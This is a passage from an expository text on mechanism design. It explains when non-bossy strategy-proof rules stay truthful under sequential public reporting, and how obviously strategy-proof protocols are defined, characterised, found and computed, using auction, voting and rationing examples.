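Schummer and Velez attribute the trouble in the open auction to bossiness. A later agent who is indifferent between several reports can let her choice depend on what she has heard, and earlier agents may then lie to influence it. If the function is non-bossy, the earlier agents seem to have no such reason to lie, because reports that are equally good for the later agent are also equally good for them.

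Several well-known strategy-proof functions are non-bossy. In *median voting*, each voter names a preferred level of, say, a tax, and the middle one takes effect. In *top trading cycles*, people who each own an item trade in rings, and everyone in a ring gets their favourite among the items still available. Non-bossiness is more restrictive when agents can pay one another. *Nonbossy Mechanisms* (2023) cites a theorem by Miyagawa that a mechanism for trading houses among their owners must use fixed prices if it is strategy-proof and non-bossy and nobody loses by taking part. In the second-price auction, by contrast, the price depends on a losing bid.

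### A non-bossy function that still rewards a lie

Schummer and Velez show that non-bossy functions are not always safe to run in sequence. Their example is the *uniform rule* for dividing a fixed supply of a good. Each person has a *peak*, the amount she wants, and loses one unit of welfare for each unit she gets above or below it. If the peaks add up to more than the supply, the rule sets a common cap. People who want less than the cap get their peak, and everyone else gets the cap. If the peaks add up to less than the supply, the rule sets a common floor in the same way, so that the whole supply is used.

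This rule is strategy-proof. For example, someone who gets the cap cannot get more by claiming a higher peak, and claiming a peak below the cap would move her share further from her true peak. *Robust implementation in approximate payoff-monotone equilibrium* (2019) explains that the other people's reports determine a range of shares, and each person gets the share in that range closest to her reported peak. A lie that does not make her worse off therefore leaves her own share unchanged, and because the uniform rule is also non-bossy, it leaves the other shares unchanged too.

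In the example, Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan divide 4 units and announce their peaks in that order. Ben's peak is 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the others want. The other three peaks follow one of three equally likely patterns:

| Ann | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone knows these probabilities but sees only their own peak. Suppose everyone's strategy is to be honest, with two exceptions. Ann says 2.5 when her peak is 3, and Ben says 2 if he hears Ann say 3, even when his peak is 1. The following table shows what can happen when the true peaks are 3, 1, 0 and 0.

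| Behaviour | Reports | Shares | Ann's loss | Ben's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone follows the strategies above | 2.5, 1, 0, 0 | 2.5, 1, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ann is honest and Ben reacts | 3, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ann speaks without knowing Ben's peak. If his peak is 2, she gets 2 units whether she says 2.5 or her true peak of 3. If his peak is 1, she gets 2.5 units by saying 2.5 but only 2 by saying 3. Her average loss is 0.75 if she lies and 1 if she tells the truth, so she strictly prefers to lie. If Ben were always honest, her average loss from telling the truth would be only 0.5.

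Ben's reaction depends on what he infers from hearing 3, which Ann never says in this equilibrium. He concludes that her peak is really 2, which would mean that Cleo and Dan also want 2 units each. Units would then be so scarce that he would get 1 whether he said 1 or 2, so he expects no harm from exaggerating. But when Ann's peak is 3, Cleo and Dan ask for nothing, and Ben gets 2 units when he may have wanted only 1. His lie then harms both him and Ann, which is consistent with non-bossiness.

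Ben's belief satisfies the requirement about rare mistakes, though it may look contrived. Suppose Ann says 3 by mistake with probability 0.01 when her peak is 2, and with probability 0.0001 when it is 2.5 or 3. Since the three peaks are equally likely, someone who hears 3 should be 98% sure that her peak is 2. If the first probability shrinks toward zero and the second remains its square, that 98% rises toward 100%.

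In their online appendix, Schummer and Velez also ask whether Ben should suspect a different peak, given what Ann stands to gain or lose by saying 3. With a peak of 2, she gets 1 unit whether she says 2 or 3, so she loses nothing by saying 3. With a peak of 2.5 or 3, Ben's reaction would leave her worse off than in equilibrium. A peak of 2 therefore best explains the surprising report. The equilibrium passes two standard tests for unreasonable beliefs, one by Cho and Kreps and a more general one by Govindan and Wilson.

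### When every equilibrium is as good as honesty

In the example, Ben can sometimes infer for certain from Ann's peak what Cleo and Dan want. Schummer and Velez exclude such cases with a condition on the prior called *Cartesian support*. It requires that, for any two possible profiles of types, replacing one agent's type in the first with her type in the second gives another possible profile. Knowing some agents' types therefore never rules out a type that another agent might otherwise have. The example violates the condition because Ann can have a peak of 3 and Cleo can have a peak of 2, but never both at once. The condition does allow correlation, so a high peak for Ann could make low peaks for Cleo and Dan very likely.

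Suppose a function is strategy-proof and non-bossy, the prior has Cartesian support, and the agents report in a fixed order known to everyone. Schummer and Velez prove that in every sequential equilibrium, all agents then get the same welfare as under honest reporting, and honesty is a best response for each of them. The proof works backwards from the last agent.

1. The last agent has heard all the other reports. Honesty is a best response for her, so she will lie only if the lie is equally good for her. By non-bossiness, it is then equally good for everyone, and earlier agents can treat her as honest.
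2. The agent before her therefore faces, in effect, an honest successor. Whatever type the successor has, honesty does at least as well as a lie. An agent who lies must therefore expect the lie to do equally well against every type of the successor that she considers possible.
3. Cartesian support ensures that she considers every type the successor could actually have to be possible, even after a surprising report. Her lie therefore does equally well against the successor's true type, and by non-bossiness it affects nobody else's welfare.
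4. The same reasoning applies to each earlier agent in turn.

Ben's reaction in the rationing example gets past step 2 but fails at step 3. He has ruled out the peaks that Cleo and Dan really have, so a lie that he thinks won't hurt him leaves him worse off. This cannot happen with only two agents, because the first has no earlier reports to misread and the second has nobody's type left to guess.

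Schummer and Velez consider the condition harmless in many applications, especially when the agents do not know one another well. It fails if, for example, everyone knows that two of the agents are siblings with identical preferences, or competitors with opposed ones. With finitely many types, almost every prior satisfies it. But the proof assumes that agents give weight to every possibility, however unlikely, and people may not. If Ben thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that Cleo and Dan wanted nothing, he would have only a very weak reason to be honest.

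### Random orders

If the organiser draws the order at random and announces the reports without names, agents can also be mistaken about who has spoken. Schummer and Velez's second example has 8 units and independent peaks. Ann, Ben and Cleo nearly always want 2.5 units but occasionally want 2.9 or 3. Dan nearly always wants nothing but occasionally wants 2 or 3. Suppose Ann speaks first and wants 3. If she says so, Ben and Cleo assume that the speaker was Dan. They infer that everyone yet to speak wants a lot, and that each person will therefore get 2 units whatever they say. If they speak before Dan, they claim 3 too. In the most common case, where Ben and Cleo want 2.5 each and Dan wants nothing, Ann's honest report leaves her about 0.19 units short on average. If she says 2.9, she is only 0.1 short.

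The prior in this example has Cartesian support, since the peaks are independent. For random orders, Schummer and Velez therefore require *symmetric* Cartesian support: all agents draw their types from the same set, and every combination is possible. They also require the function to be *weakly anonymous*, so that an agent's welfare stays the same when the other agents swap reports among themselves. The uniform rule is anonymous, so the problem here comes from Dan's different set of possible peaks. Top trading cycles is not even weakly anonymous, because Ann's welfare depends on whether the owner of the item she wants is willing to give it up.

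### Agents who know one another's types

The lies in both examples depend on agents learning about one another's types from reports, which cannot happen when they already know those types. Ben would know that Cleo and Dan wanted nothing, so hearing Ann report 3 would not change his mind.

An earlier result suggested that complete information would remove the problem. In *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, Marx and Swinkels (1997) study solving games by repeatedly deleting strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. What remains generally depends on the order of deletion, but they identify a class of games in which the order does not matter. The condition defining this class resembles non-bossiness but is stronger. Schummer and Velez note that if a strategy-proof function meets this stronger condition and agents know one another's types, then under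 sequential reporting every equilibrium that remains one from each point of the game onwards gives the same payoffs as honesty. Their own theorem shows that ordinary non-bossiness is enough, because a prior that puts all its weight on a single profile has Cartesian support.

For a non-bossy function, reporting in turn can be better than reporting simultaneously. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo use median voting to set a tax, and all three know that they all want a rate of 5%. If each of them writes 9% on a sealed ballot, the result is 9%. This is an equilibrium because no one can change the result alone, though it is an odd one because an honest ballot would never do worse. Voting aloud in turn rules out this result, because if Ann says 9%, Ben can say 5%, and Cleo will then say 5% to get the rate she wants.

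Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato, cited by Schummer and Velez, studied simultaneous reporting when agents know one another's types. They found that a strategy-proof, non-bossy function has no bad equilibria only if it has a further property, which usually only certain dictatorial rules have. When agents report openly in turn, the organiser gives up truthful reporting as a dominant strategy but can gain a guarantee that every sequential equilibrium is as good as truthful reporting.

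### When everyone sees everything

An organiser might want honesty to be a dominant strategy even when reports are open, so that no agent has to rely on another's reasoning. Non-bossiness does not ensure this. In the open vote on the tax, Ben and Cleo could plan to say 9% if Ann says 5%, and 5% if she says 9%. The plan goes against their own interests, but if they followed it, Ann would do better by lying.

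Ron (2023), in *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, shows that if agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves, a strategy is dominant if and only if it is obviously dominant. An obviously dominant strategy is always dominant, because its worst result is at least as good as anything a deviation could bring.

1. Suppose honesty is not obviously dominant for Ann. Then at some point in the game, she could do worse by acting honestly and meeting one set of responses than by deviating and meeting another.
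2. The other agents see what she does. They can therefore plan to give the bad responses if she acts honestly and the good ones if she deviates.
3. Against this plan, she does better by deviating, so honesty is not dominant.

Ben's strategy in the open auction is a plan of this kind. An honest bid of 3 could leave Ann with nothing, and a bid of 10 could win her the painting for free. Ben brings about both results by bidding 4 if she bids 3 and 0 if she bids 10. In a sealed auction he would have to choose one bid for both cases, which is why honest bidding there can be dominant without being obviously dominant.

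When all moves are public and agents act one at a time, honesty cannot be dominant without also being obviously dominant. For Ann, it is both in the ascending auction and neither when the organiser asks for complete bids in turn.

### What the organiser can do

One remedy is to keep the reports secret until everyone has answered. The agents can still report on different days, but nobody can react to anyone else's report, so truthful reporting is again a dominant strategy. This works only if the agents trust the organiser not to pass on their reports and the channel is secure.

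Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, study organisers who cannot guarantee secrecy. Eavesdroppers can intercept bids in online auctions, and on blockchains, which are public transaction ledgers, fast participants can see and exploit pending transactions. Leaks are especially damaging in a first-price auction. Suppose Ann values the painting at 60 and bids 30. If Ben, who values it at 40, overhears her bid, he can bid 31 and win, even though Ann values the painting more.

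Häfner and colleagues call an equilibrium *leakage-proof* if ignoring leaks and playing as before remains an equilibrium, however the leaks occur. They show that every ex post equilibrium without randomised strategies has this property, including honest bidding in the second-price auction. However, leakage-proofness doesn't rule out other equilibria. If Ben overhears Ann's bid in a second-price auction, he may give up if it is more than he would pay, and she may overbid because she expects him to.

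If the reports must be public, the organiser can choose the order carefully. For a non-bossy function, announcing a fixed order and naming each speaker is safer than drawing the order at random, because it produces honest outcomes under weaker conditions. It can also help if the agent most likely to misread the others reports last. In the four-person rationing example, suppose Ben speaks after Ann, Cleo and Dan. He hears all three reports first, so he has nothing to guess. Cleo and Dan each know the other's peak from their own, and they learn nothing about Ben's peak from Ann's report. None of them can wrongly rule out a peak that has yet to be reported, so the backward argument works even though the prior lacks Cartesian support.

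Truthful reporting sometimes remains a dominant strategy if agents report in the right order. Suppose Ann has first choice of two paintings and Ben gets the other. If Ann reports first, nothing Ben says can affect her, and honesty is dominant for both. But if Ben reports first, Ann could plan to take whichever painting he says he prefers, and in that case he does better by lying.

For the second-price function, neither order makes honest bidding dominant for both bidders when bids are public, because the second bidder can react to the first bid. The organiser can instead change the questions, for example by running an ascending auction and asking bidders only whether they will stay in at the current price.

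## Building a protocol in which the truthful action is obviously best

Under the second-price rule, truthful bidding is obviously dominant in an ascending auction but not in a sealed-bid one. *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) defines obvious dominance exactly, for any protocol. Later work shows how to determine whether a social choice function has a protocol that satisfies this definition.

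### The definition

Let s₁ and s₂ be two plans that Ann could follow in a game tree. An information set I is an *earliest point of departure* between them if Ann could reach I under either plan and the plans prescribe different actions there. For such an I, let X(s₁, I) be the set of outcomes that are still possible once play has reached I if Ann follows s₁. This set includes the outcomes that could follow from any point in I, given anything the other players might do and any result of a random draw.

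Ann's strategy σ₁ is *obviously dominant* if, for every type θ₁, every alternative plan s₁ and every earliest point of departure I between σ₁(θ₁) and s₁,

min { u₁(x, θ₁) : x in X(σ₁(θ₁), I) } ≥ max { u₁(x, θ₁) : x in X(s₁, I) }.

The left side is her worst possible outcome if she keeps to her strategy, and the right side is her best possible outcome if she departs from it. A social choice function is *obviously strategy-proof* (OSP) if some sequential protocol implements it in obviously dominant strategies.

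Both sides of the comparison start from I, so what Ann has learned by then narrows the possible results. She can count on following the rest of her plan, but she has to allow for anything the others might do.

Obvious dominance treats random draws the same way as other people's choices, whereas ordinary dominance averages over the draws. Suppose a machine takes Ben's place in the first-price auction and draws its bid uniformly at random between 0 and 50. Bidding half her value is now a dominant strategy for Ann, because it gives her the highest average gain and nobody else is acting. It is not obviously dominant, because if the painting is worth 60 to her, a bid of 30 could lose, while a bid of 20 could win and gain her 40.

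Li also proves that if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy, no group of agents can all do strictly better by departing from their strategies together. Suppose a group could. One member must depart first, and until then play is the same as if everyone had kept to their strategies. Her departure therefore leads to a better result for her than one she could have got by keeping to her strategy, which contradicts obvious dominance.

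The running example is a small auction in which Ann and Ben each value a painting at 1, 2 or 3. The bidder with the higher value wins and pays the other's value, and Ann wins ties.

| | Ben's value is 1 | Ben's value is 2 | Ben's value is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's value is 1** | Ann wins, pays 1 | Ben wins, pays 1 | Ben wins, pays 1 |
| **Ann's value is 2** | Ann wins, pays 1 | Ann wins, pays 2 | Ben wins, pays 2 |
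| **Ann's value is 3** | Ann wins, pays 1 | Ann wins, pays 2 | Ann wins, pays 3 |

This function is strategy-proof, so honesty is dominant, but it is not obviously dominant if the bids are sealed. If Ann's value is 2, an honest bid could gain her nothing, while a bid of 1 could win the painting for 1 and gain her 1.

### Agents who cannot reason case by case

To see that an honest bid of 2 is best, Ann has to work out that whenever a bid of 1 would win, a bid of 2 would also win at the same price. Psychologists and economists call this *contingent reasoning*. Li asks which dominant strategies an agent could recognise without it.

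Suppose Ann knows which results can follow each of her bids, but not how the results of different bids match up. She then cannot tell the real auction from the altered one in this table:

| Ben's bid | Real auction: Ann bids 2 | Real auction: Ann bids 1 | Altered auction: Ann bids 2 | Altered auction: Ann bids 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wins, pays 1 | wins, pays 1 | wins, pays 1 | loses |
| 2 | wins, pays 2 | loses | wins, pays 2 | loses |
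| 3 | loses | loses | loses | wins, pays 1 |

In both auctions, a bid of 2 can win at a price of 1, win at a price of 2, or lose, and a bid of 1 can win at a price of 1 or lose. But in the altered auction, Ann does better by bidding 1 when Ben bids 3, so an honest bid of 2 is not a dominant strategy.

Li makes this precise for any game tree. Ann's *experience* is the sequence of information sets she has reached and actions she has taken. Two mechanisms are *indistinguishable* to her if, after some relabelling of her information sets and actions, the same experiences can occur in both and each experience can end in the same outcomes. Li proves that a strategy for Ann is obviously dominant in a mechanism if and only if the matching strategy is dominant, in the ordinary sense, in every mechanism she cannot distinguish from that one.

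To prove the first direction, suppose a strategy is not obviously dominant. Then at some earliest point of departure, its worst result is worse than the best result of departing. Li constructs an indistinguishable mechanism in which the others' behaviour brings about the bad result if Ann keeps to the strategy and the good one if she departs, so the strategy is not dominant there. The altered auction is a simple example. Conversely, suppose the strategy is not dominant in some indistinguishable mechanism. Then there is an earliest information set at which Ann could gain by departing. The same two results can follow the matching actions in the original mechanism, so the strategy is not obviously dominant there.

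In a third-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid, and bidding above one's value can be profitable. For any bid, the possible results look the same as in a second-price auction, since the bidder either wins and pays no more than her bid or loses and pays nothing. Someone who confuses the two may therefore overbid in a second-price auction. By the theorem, an obviously dominant strategy is one that remains a best response under every such confusion.

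This definition models one particular limitation. Ann still has to know every result that can follow each action and foresee her own later moves. In *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness*, Bade and Gonczarowski (2016) found that some protocols that meet the definition are so intricate that few people would call them easy to understand. They suggest an alternative standard, under which a protocol is simple if a few short arguments can show that honesty is best at every point.

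### Why the direct mechanism is no longer a test

A sequential protocol can make truthful action obviously dominant even when the direct mechanism for the same function does not. The three-value auction below is an example.

The proof of the revelation principle fails at the step where the organiser takes Ann's report at the start and carries out her plan for her. In a sequential protocol, she may decide whether to act as type 2 or type 1 only after Ben has revealed something. Collecting all the reports at once makes her decide at the start, when more results are possible whether she is honest or lies. The worst result of honesty may then be worse, and the best result of lying may be better.

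Two theorems greatly reduce the number of game trees the organiser has to search. Without them, the organiser would seem to need to search every tree, including those with hidden moves, random draws and actions that look nothing like reports.

### Taking turns to announce a set of types

Mackenzie (2018), in *A revelation principle for obviously strategy-proof implementation*, calls the reduced form a *round-table mechanism*. Agents speak one at a time, and everyone hears each announcement. On her turn, an agent announces a set of types, claiming that it contains her own. The sets she can choose from partition all her possible types on her first turn, and the set she last announced on each later turn. She is honest if she always chooses the set that contains her true type.

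The *gradual revelation mechanisms* of Bade and Gonczarowski are round-table mechanisms with a few extra rules. No agent speaks twice in a row, every turn offers a real choice, and an agent who can determine her own outcome does so immediately and reveals her exact type.

Both papers prove that if some protocol implements a function in obviously dominant strategies, then so does a protocol of their restricted kind, in which honesty is the obviously dominant strategy. Their proofs transform the original protocol in stages, and the steps below combine the two proofs.

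1. **Fix the random draws.** Suppose the organiser tosses a coin during play. Choose one result in advance, say heads, and delete the branches that follow tails. The function assigns a single outcome to each profile of types, so the protocol already had to produce that outcome after heads. Deleting branches only removes possible results, so the worst result of honesty cannot fall and the best result of departing cannot rise.
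2. **Remove repeated visits to one information set.** A forgetful agent may come to the same information set twice without knowing it. Her strategy prescribes the same action each time, so she has no real choice on the second visit. Delete the other branches at that point and then the point itself. This too only removes possible results.
3. **Make every move public.** Split every information set into single points. Ann's worst result from honesty was at least as good as her best result from departing across all the points together, so the same holds at each point separately. Public moves let Ben react to what Ann does, which destroyed ordinary dominance in the open second-price auction. Obvious dominance is safe because it already set Ben's worst response to honesty against his best response to a departure.
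4. **Delete whatever no type would do.** If no profile of types leads to a branch when everyone follows their strategy, remove it. Li calls this the *pruning principle*, and it works for the same reason as the first step.
5. **Rename the actions.** At each of Ann's turns, label every action with the set of her types that would take it. Taking the action now means announcing that set. The tree and its outcomes stay the same.
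6. **Merge turns.** If the organiser asks Ann whether her value is at least 2 and, after a yes, immediately asks whether it is at least 3, replace the two questions with one that has three answers. Ben does nothing in between, so Ann learns nothing and the results that can follow each final answer are unchanged. Also remove any turn with only one possible answer, since it involves no comparison.
7. **Let agents finish early.** Suppose one of Ann's types is certain of a particular result for herself if she stays honest, whatever the others do. Let that type announce herself exactly and stop. She might otherwise have given the same answers as another type for a while. If the two types would have parted later, each would already have done at least as well by her own strategy as by copying the other. If they would never have parted, they would have got the same result. It is therefore safe to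 separate them now.

Step 7 belongs only to gradual revelation. A round-table mechanism doesn't need it, or the merging in step 6.

In the resulting protocol, the organiser can check each turn using only the social choice function. Suppose it is Ann's turn, and let T₂ be the set of Ben's types that fit what he has announced so far. For any two of Ann's remaining types θ₁ and θ₁′ that would give different answers, the condition is

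min { u₁(f(θ₁, θ₂), θ₁) : θ₂ in T₂ } ≥ max { u₁(f(θ₁′, θ₂), θ₁) : θ₂ in T₂ }.

A question that satisfies this for all such pairs is an *obvious question*.

Mackenzie also proves that a function is OSP if and only if some round-table mechanism makes honesty dominant in the ordinary sense. This agrees with Ron's finding that ordinary and obvious dominance coincide when agents move one at a time in public. An organiser who considers only round-table mechanisms can therefore use ordinary dominance as her standard.

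Mackenzie's theorem starts from a wider class of protocols than Bade and Gonczarowski's, including those in which an agent doesn't know whether she has already acted. This can happen when the agent is a firm whose employees the organiser interviews separately, without telling any of them what their colleagues said. If such interviews can implement a function in obviously dominant strategies, so can a public conversation with one representative from each firm.

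When the function prescribes a lottery, the organiser needs only a single random draw at the start, which selects a round-table mechanism, and no randomness after that. Suppose the function assigns three objects to three people by letting them choose in a random order. If the organiser draws the order first, it is obviously best for each person to take her favourite remaining object when her turn comes. Mackenzie shows that no round-table mechanism works if the organiser draws the order only after the conversation has ended, because people would then be choosing between lotteries.

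With the classical revelation principle, the organiser has one mechanism to check. These theorems narrow the search to a class of mechanisms, so the organiser still has to find the right one.

### The auction with three values, question by question

The organiser might start by asking Ann, "Is your value at least 2?" Suppose it is exactly 2. If she says yes and stays honest, she may gain nothing, because Ben's value may be 2 or 3. If she says no, she will win at a price of 1 when Ben's value is 1, and gain 1. The truthful answer is therefore not obviously best, because her worst result from honesty, 0, is lower than her best result from lying, 1.

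Asking Ben first at each price solves the problem:

| Question | Values still possible | Worst result of honesty | Best result of a false answer | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, at least 2? | Ann 1, 2 or 3; Ben 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | Ann wins, pays 1 |
| Ann, at least 2? | Ann 1, 2 or 3; Ben 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | Ben wins, pays 1 |
| Ben, at least 3? | Ann 2 or 3; Ben 2 or 3 | 0 | 0 | Ann wins, pays 2 |
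| Ann, at least 3? | Ann 2 or 3; Ben 3 | 0 | −1 if her value is 2, 0 if it is 3 | Ben wins, pays 2 |

If Ben answers no to *Ben, at least 2?*, Ann wins and he gets nothing. When his value is 2 or 3, answering honestly never leaves him worse off than that, so he has no reason to say no. When his value is 1, a false yes could win him the painting at a price of 1, for no gain, or at a price of 2, for a loss of 1.

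Ann must now say whether her value is at least 2. Ben has already said yes, so she can no longer win at a price of 1. If she says no, she is certain to gain nothing. If her value is 2 or 3, saying yes and answering truthfully from then on cannot leave her worse off than that. If her value is 1, a false yes can at best gain her nothing, and she may have to pay 2 or 3.

When Ben is asked whether his value is at least 3, Ann's value is at least 2. If he says no, he loses, because she wins a tie at 2. If his value is 3, he therefore risks nothing by saying yes. If his value is 2, a false yes gains him nothing, because he either loses or pays 2 for the painting.

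When Ann is asked whether her value is at least 3, Ben's value must be 3. If she says yes, she wins and pays 3, so she gains nothing if her value is 3 and loses 1 if it is 2. If she says no, she gets nothing.

The auction ends as soon as an answer fixes the outcome. For example, if Ben says no to the first question, Ann wins for 1 whatever her value is, so the organiser does not need to ask her anything. The four questions lead to five possible endings, which cover all nine profiles of values.

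This protocol is an ascending auction in which the bidder who would lose a tie must answer first at each price. If he says no, he is certain to get nothing, but if the bidder who wins ties says no, she might still win the painting at the previous price.

### A procedure for finding the questions

In this example, the order is easy to guess from the ascending auction. Xiong gives a procedure that requires no guessing and uses only the social choice function.

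The procedure starts with all profiles of types. For each agent, it links two of her remaining types if no question could separate them while keeping the truthful answer obviously best. This happens when one type's best possible outcome from imitating the other is better for it than its worst possible outcome from being honest. The procedure then groups types connected by a chain of links into a *bundle*. If type 1 is linked to type 2 and type 2 to type 3, all three belong in the same bundle, because any question that separated 1 from 3 would also separate 2 from one of them.

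Next, the procedure splits each agent's types into her bundles and keeps only the bundles that contain the true types. Fewer types now remain possible, so some links may disappear. The procedure then redraws the links and repeats. The function is OSP if and only if the procedure narrows every profile of types to that profile alone within some fixed number of rounds.

For the auction, when both values are 3, the rounds are as follows:

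| Round | Ann's remaining values | Ben's remaining values | Ann's bundles | Ben's bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | {1}, {2, 3} | {2, 3} |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | {2, 3} | {2}, {3} |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 3 | {2}, {3} | {3} |

In round 1, the procedure cannot separate Ann's values, because if Ben's value were 1, she could always gain by imitating a lower value. It can separate Ben's value of 1 from his other values. In round 2, Ben's value is at least 2, so the procedure can separate Ann's value of 1 from her other values. The splits reproduce the four questions in the right order. For other profiles, the process eventually leaves this path, but only once the outcome is fixed. The remaining types then don't affect anyone's welfare, so the procedure can separate them at once.

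The procedure works because obvious dominance is *monotonic*, meaning that ruling out some of the others' types can remove links but cannot create new ones. With fewer cases to consider, the worst result of honesty cannot get worse and the best result of lying cannot get better.

Suppose first that the procedure reaches every profile. The organiser can split each round into a series of questions, asking each agent in turn which of her bundles contains her type. If Ann answers before Ben, her answer shrinks the set of possibilities he faces, and by monotonicity the truthful answer to his question is still obviously best.

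Now suppose some obviously strategy-proof protocol exists. The procedure always narrows the types at least as far as that protocol does. Both start with every type. If the procedure's remaining set lies inside the protocol's, any two types linked in the smaller set are also linked in the larger one, so the protocol must keep them together too. The procedure's set therefore stays inside the protocol's after the next round. Since the protocol eventually fixes the outcome, the procedure does too.

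When a function is not OSP, the procedure gets stuck at a set in which each agent's remaining types form a single bundle. A three-person majority vote between two options gets stuck in round 1, because any voter could lose after an honest vote and win after a false one.

Xiong contrasts this test with the earlier theorems, which narrow the search from all protocols to a smaller class. His test checks conditions on types and outcomes directly, as the classical revelation principle does. It applies to any monotonic standard that meets two mild technical conditions.

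### How much computation the answer takes

Golowich and Li (2022), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, had already used the same bundles to measure how hard the problem is for a computer. Each point in their graph is a set of type profiles that might remain, formed from one subset of types for each agent. An arrow leads from one set to a smaller one if the answer to an obvious yes-or-no question could narrow the first to the second. A function is OSP if and only if a path of arrows leads from the set of all profiles to each individual profile.

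The graph is too large to search point by point. If Ann and Ben have ten types each, it has 1,023 × 1,023 points, which is more than a million. Golowich and Li avoid this with a *greedy* algorithm, which takes any available step and never goes back:

1. Find an agent whose remaining types form more than one bundle. If there is none and more than one profile remains, the function is not OSP.
2. Ask that agent which bundle contains her type.
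3. Repeat for each possible answer until only single profiles remain.

It doesn't matter which agent the algorithm picks, because if answering a question truthfully is obviously best, it remains so as the possibilities shrink. If the algorithm succeeds, the questions it asked form a suitable protocol.

Golowich and Li measure running time relative to the size of the input, a table of payoffs with one entry for each type of each agent at each profile of reports. With two agents and ten types each, this table has 20 × 100 = 2,000 entries. Checking ordinary strategy-proofness takes time proportional to the size of the table. For obvious strategy-proofness, the bound is the size of the table multiplied by the total number of types, here 2,000 × 20 = 40,000, up to a constant factor. Both problems are therefore solvable in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some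 fixed power of the size of the input.

A full table is impractical with many agents. Twenty bidders with three possible values each have about 3.5 billion profiles. If each agent's welfare depends only on how many of the others have each type, not on who they are, a much shorter table is enough. The other nineteen bidders can be spread over three values in only 210 ways. For such functions, Golowich and Li give an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of agents when the number of types per agent is fixed. The complete protocol may be too large to write down, but a second algorithm works out during play whom to ask next and which answers to offer.

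The problem is harder when the input is a compact set of rules. Golowich and Li represent these rules as a *Boolean circuit*, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. A small circuit can describe a function whose payoff table would be enormous. They prove that checking ordinary strategy-proofness and checking obvious strategy-proofness are then both *co-NP-complete*. Every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and each problem is as hard as any other with this property.

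One profile of types at which someone gains by lying is enough to prove that a rule is not strategy-proof. Proving that it is not obviously strategy-proof takes a set of types at which the greedy algorithm would be stuck, with enough links to show that each agent's types in the set form one bundle. Any such set is proof, even if the algorithm would never reach it. If a suitable protocol existed, deleting all types outside the set would leave a suitable protocol for the smaller problem, and its first real question would have to separate some of the remaining types, which the links rule out.

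To show that the problems are this hard, Golowich and Li build a function out of an arbitrary logical formula. Ann is the only agent who cares about the outcome. With one of her types, she wants outcome 1 but gets outcome 0 if she is honest. If she lies, the outcome is 1 whenever the others' types make the formula true. Honesty is therefore dominant exactly when no combination of the others' types makes the formula true, and checking this is a standard co-NP-complete problem. The same example covers obvious strategy-proofness, since the organiser can ask everyone else first. Ann then faces no uncertainty when she answers, so a dominant answer is also obviously dominant.

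These classifications do not depend on any unproved assumption. The conclusion that no polynomial-time method can solve either problem for all circuits does depend on one, the conjecture that P ≠ NP. It says roughly that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve, and as of December 2026 nobody has proved or refuted it. Even if it is false, the two problems are comparable in difficulty, because a polynomial-time method for either would yield one for the other.

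## Which auctions, votes and matchings pass the obviousness test

The greedy algorithm checks one function at a time to determine whether it is OSP. For several common types of problem, researchers have described all the OSP functions. Which functions are OSP depends mainly on whether the organiser can use payments and on which preferences the agents might have.

### Bidders who are either in or out

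In many problems, an agent cares only about money and whether she is in or out. In a one-item auction, only the winner is in. If three neighbours decide whether to dig a shared well, either all are in or none are. An agent's type is the value she puts on being in.

Li proves that if values can lie anywhere in some range, every OSP protocol for such problems is essentially a *personal-clock auction*. Each agent has her own clock, which shows a price for being in. The price can only rise, and she must have a chance to quit whenever it does. If she quits, she is out and pays a fixed amount, usually zero. The organiser can decide almost everything else, including whether to start the clocks at different prices, make them depend on what other agents do, or force an agent out. In a mirror-image version, the clock shows a falling payment for being out. For example, a farmer selling a field watches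 the buyer's offer fall, and she keeps the field once the offer drops below what it is worth to her.

The protocol needs this shape because any question that separates a high value of Ann's from a low one must guarantee either that she wins if she gives the high answer or that she loses if she gives the low one. Suppose a question guaranteed neither, so that she could lose after the high answer and win after the low one. If her value is high, honesty is obviously best only if losing after the high answer is at least as good for her as winning after the low one. If her value is low, it is obviously best only if winning after the low answer is at least as good as losing after the high one. These conditions cannot both hold, whatever the payments, because winning is worth more to her when her value is high.

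Some efficient rules fail for this reason. Suppose a hall has two rooms to let. Ann and Ben want one room each, which is worth 1 or 3 to them. Cleo needs both rooms, and the pair is worth 3 or 5 to her. The organiser wants the highest total value:

| Ann's and Ben's values | Cleo's value is 3 | Cleo's value is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Cleo wins | Cleo wins |
| 1 and 3, in either order | Ann and Ben win | Cleo wins |
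| 3 and 3 | Ann and Ben win | Ann and Ben win |

With suitable payments, this rule is strategy-proof. But each of the three people could win or lose whatever their value, so the protocol fails the obviousness test whoever the organiser asks first.

Ferraioli, Penna and Ventre (2020), in *Two-way Greedy*, prove that when each agent has finitely many possible values, a function is OSP if and only if a greedy procedure that can mix two directions computes it. Working forwards, the procedure admits the agent with the highest priority if there is room. Working backwards, it removes the agent with the lowest priority until the rest fit. Each agent is asked about only one end of her remaining range, either whether her value is the highest it could be or whether it is the lowest. The direction can change only when the result is still undecided for just one of her possible values.

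Letting the two rooms is a small *knapsack auction*, in which bidders want different quantities of a limited supply. If the organiser knows how much each of the n bidders wants, a clock auction can guarantee total value within a factor of order log n of the best possible. Ferraioli and colleagues show that no OSP protocol can do much better.

### Several items at once

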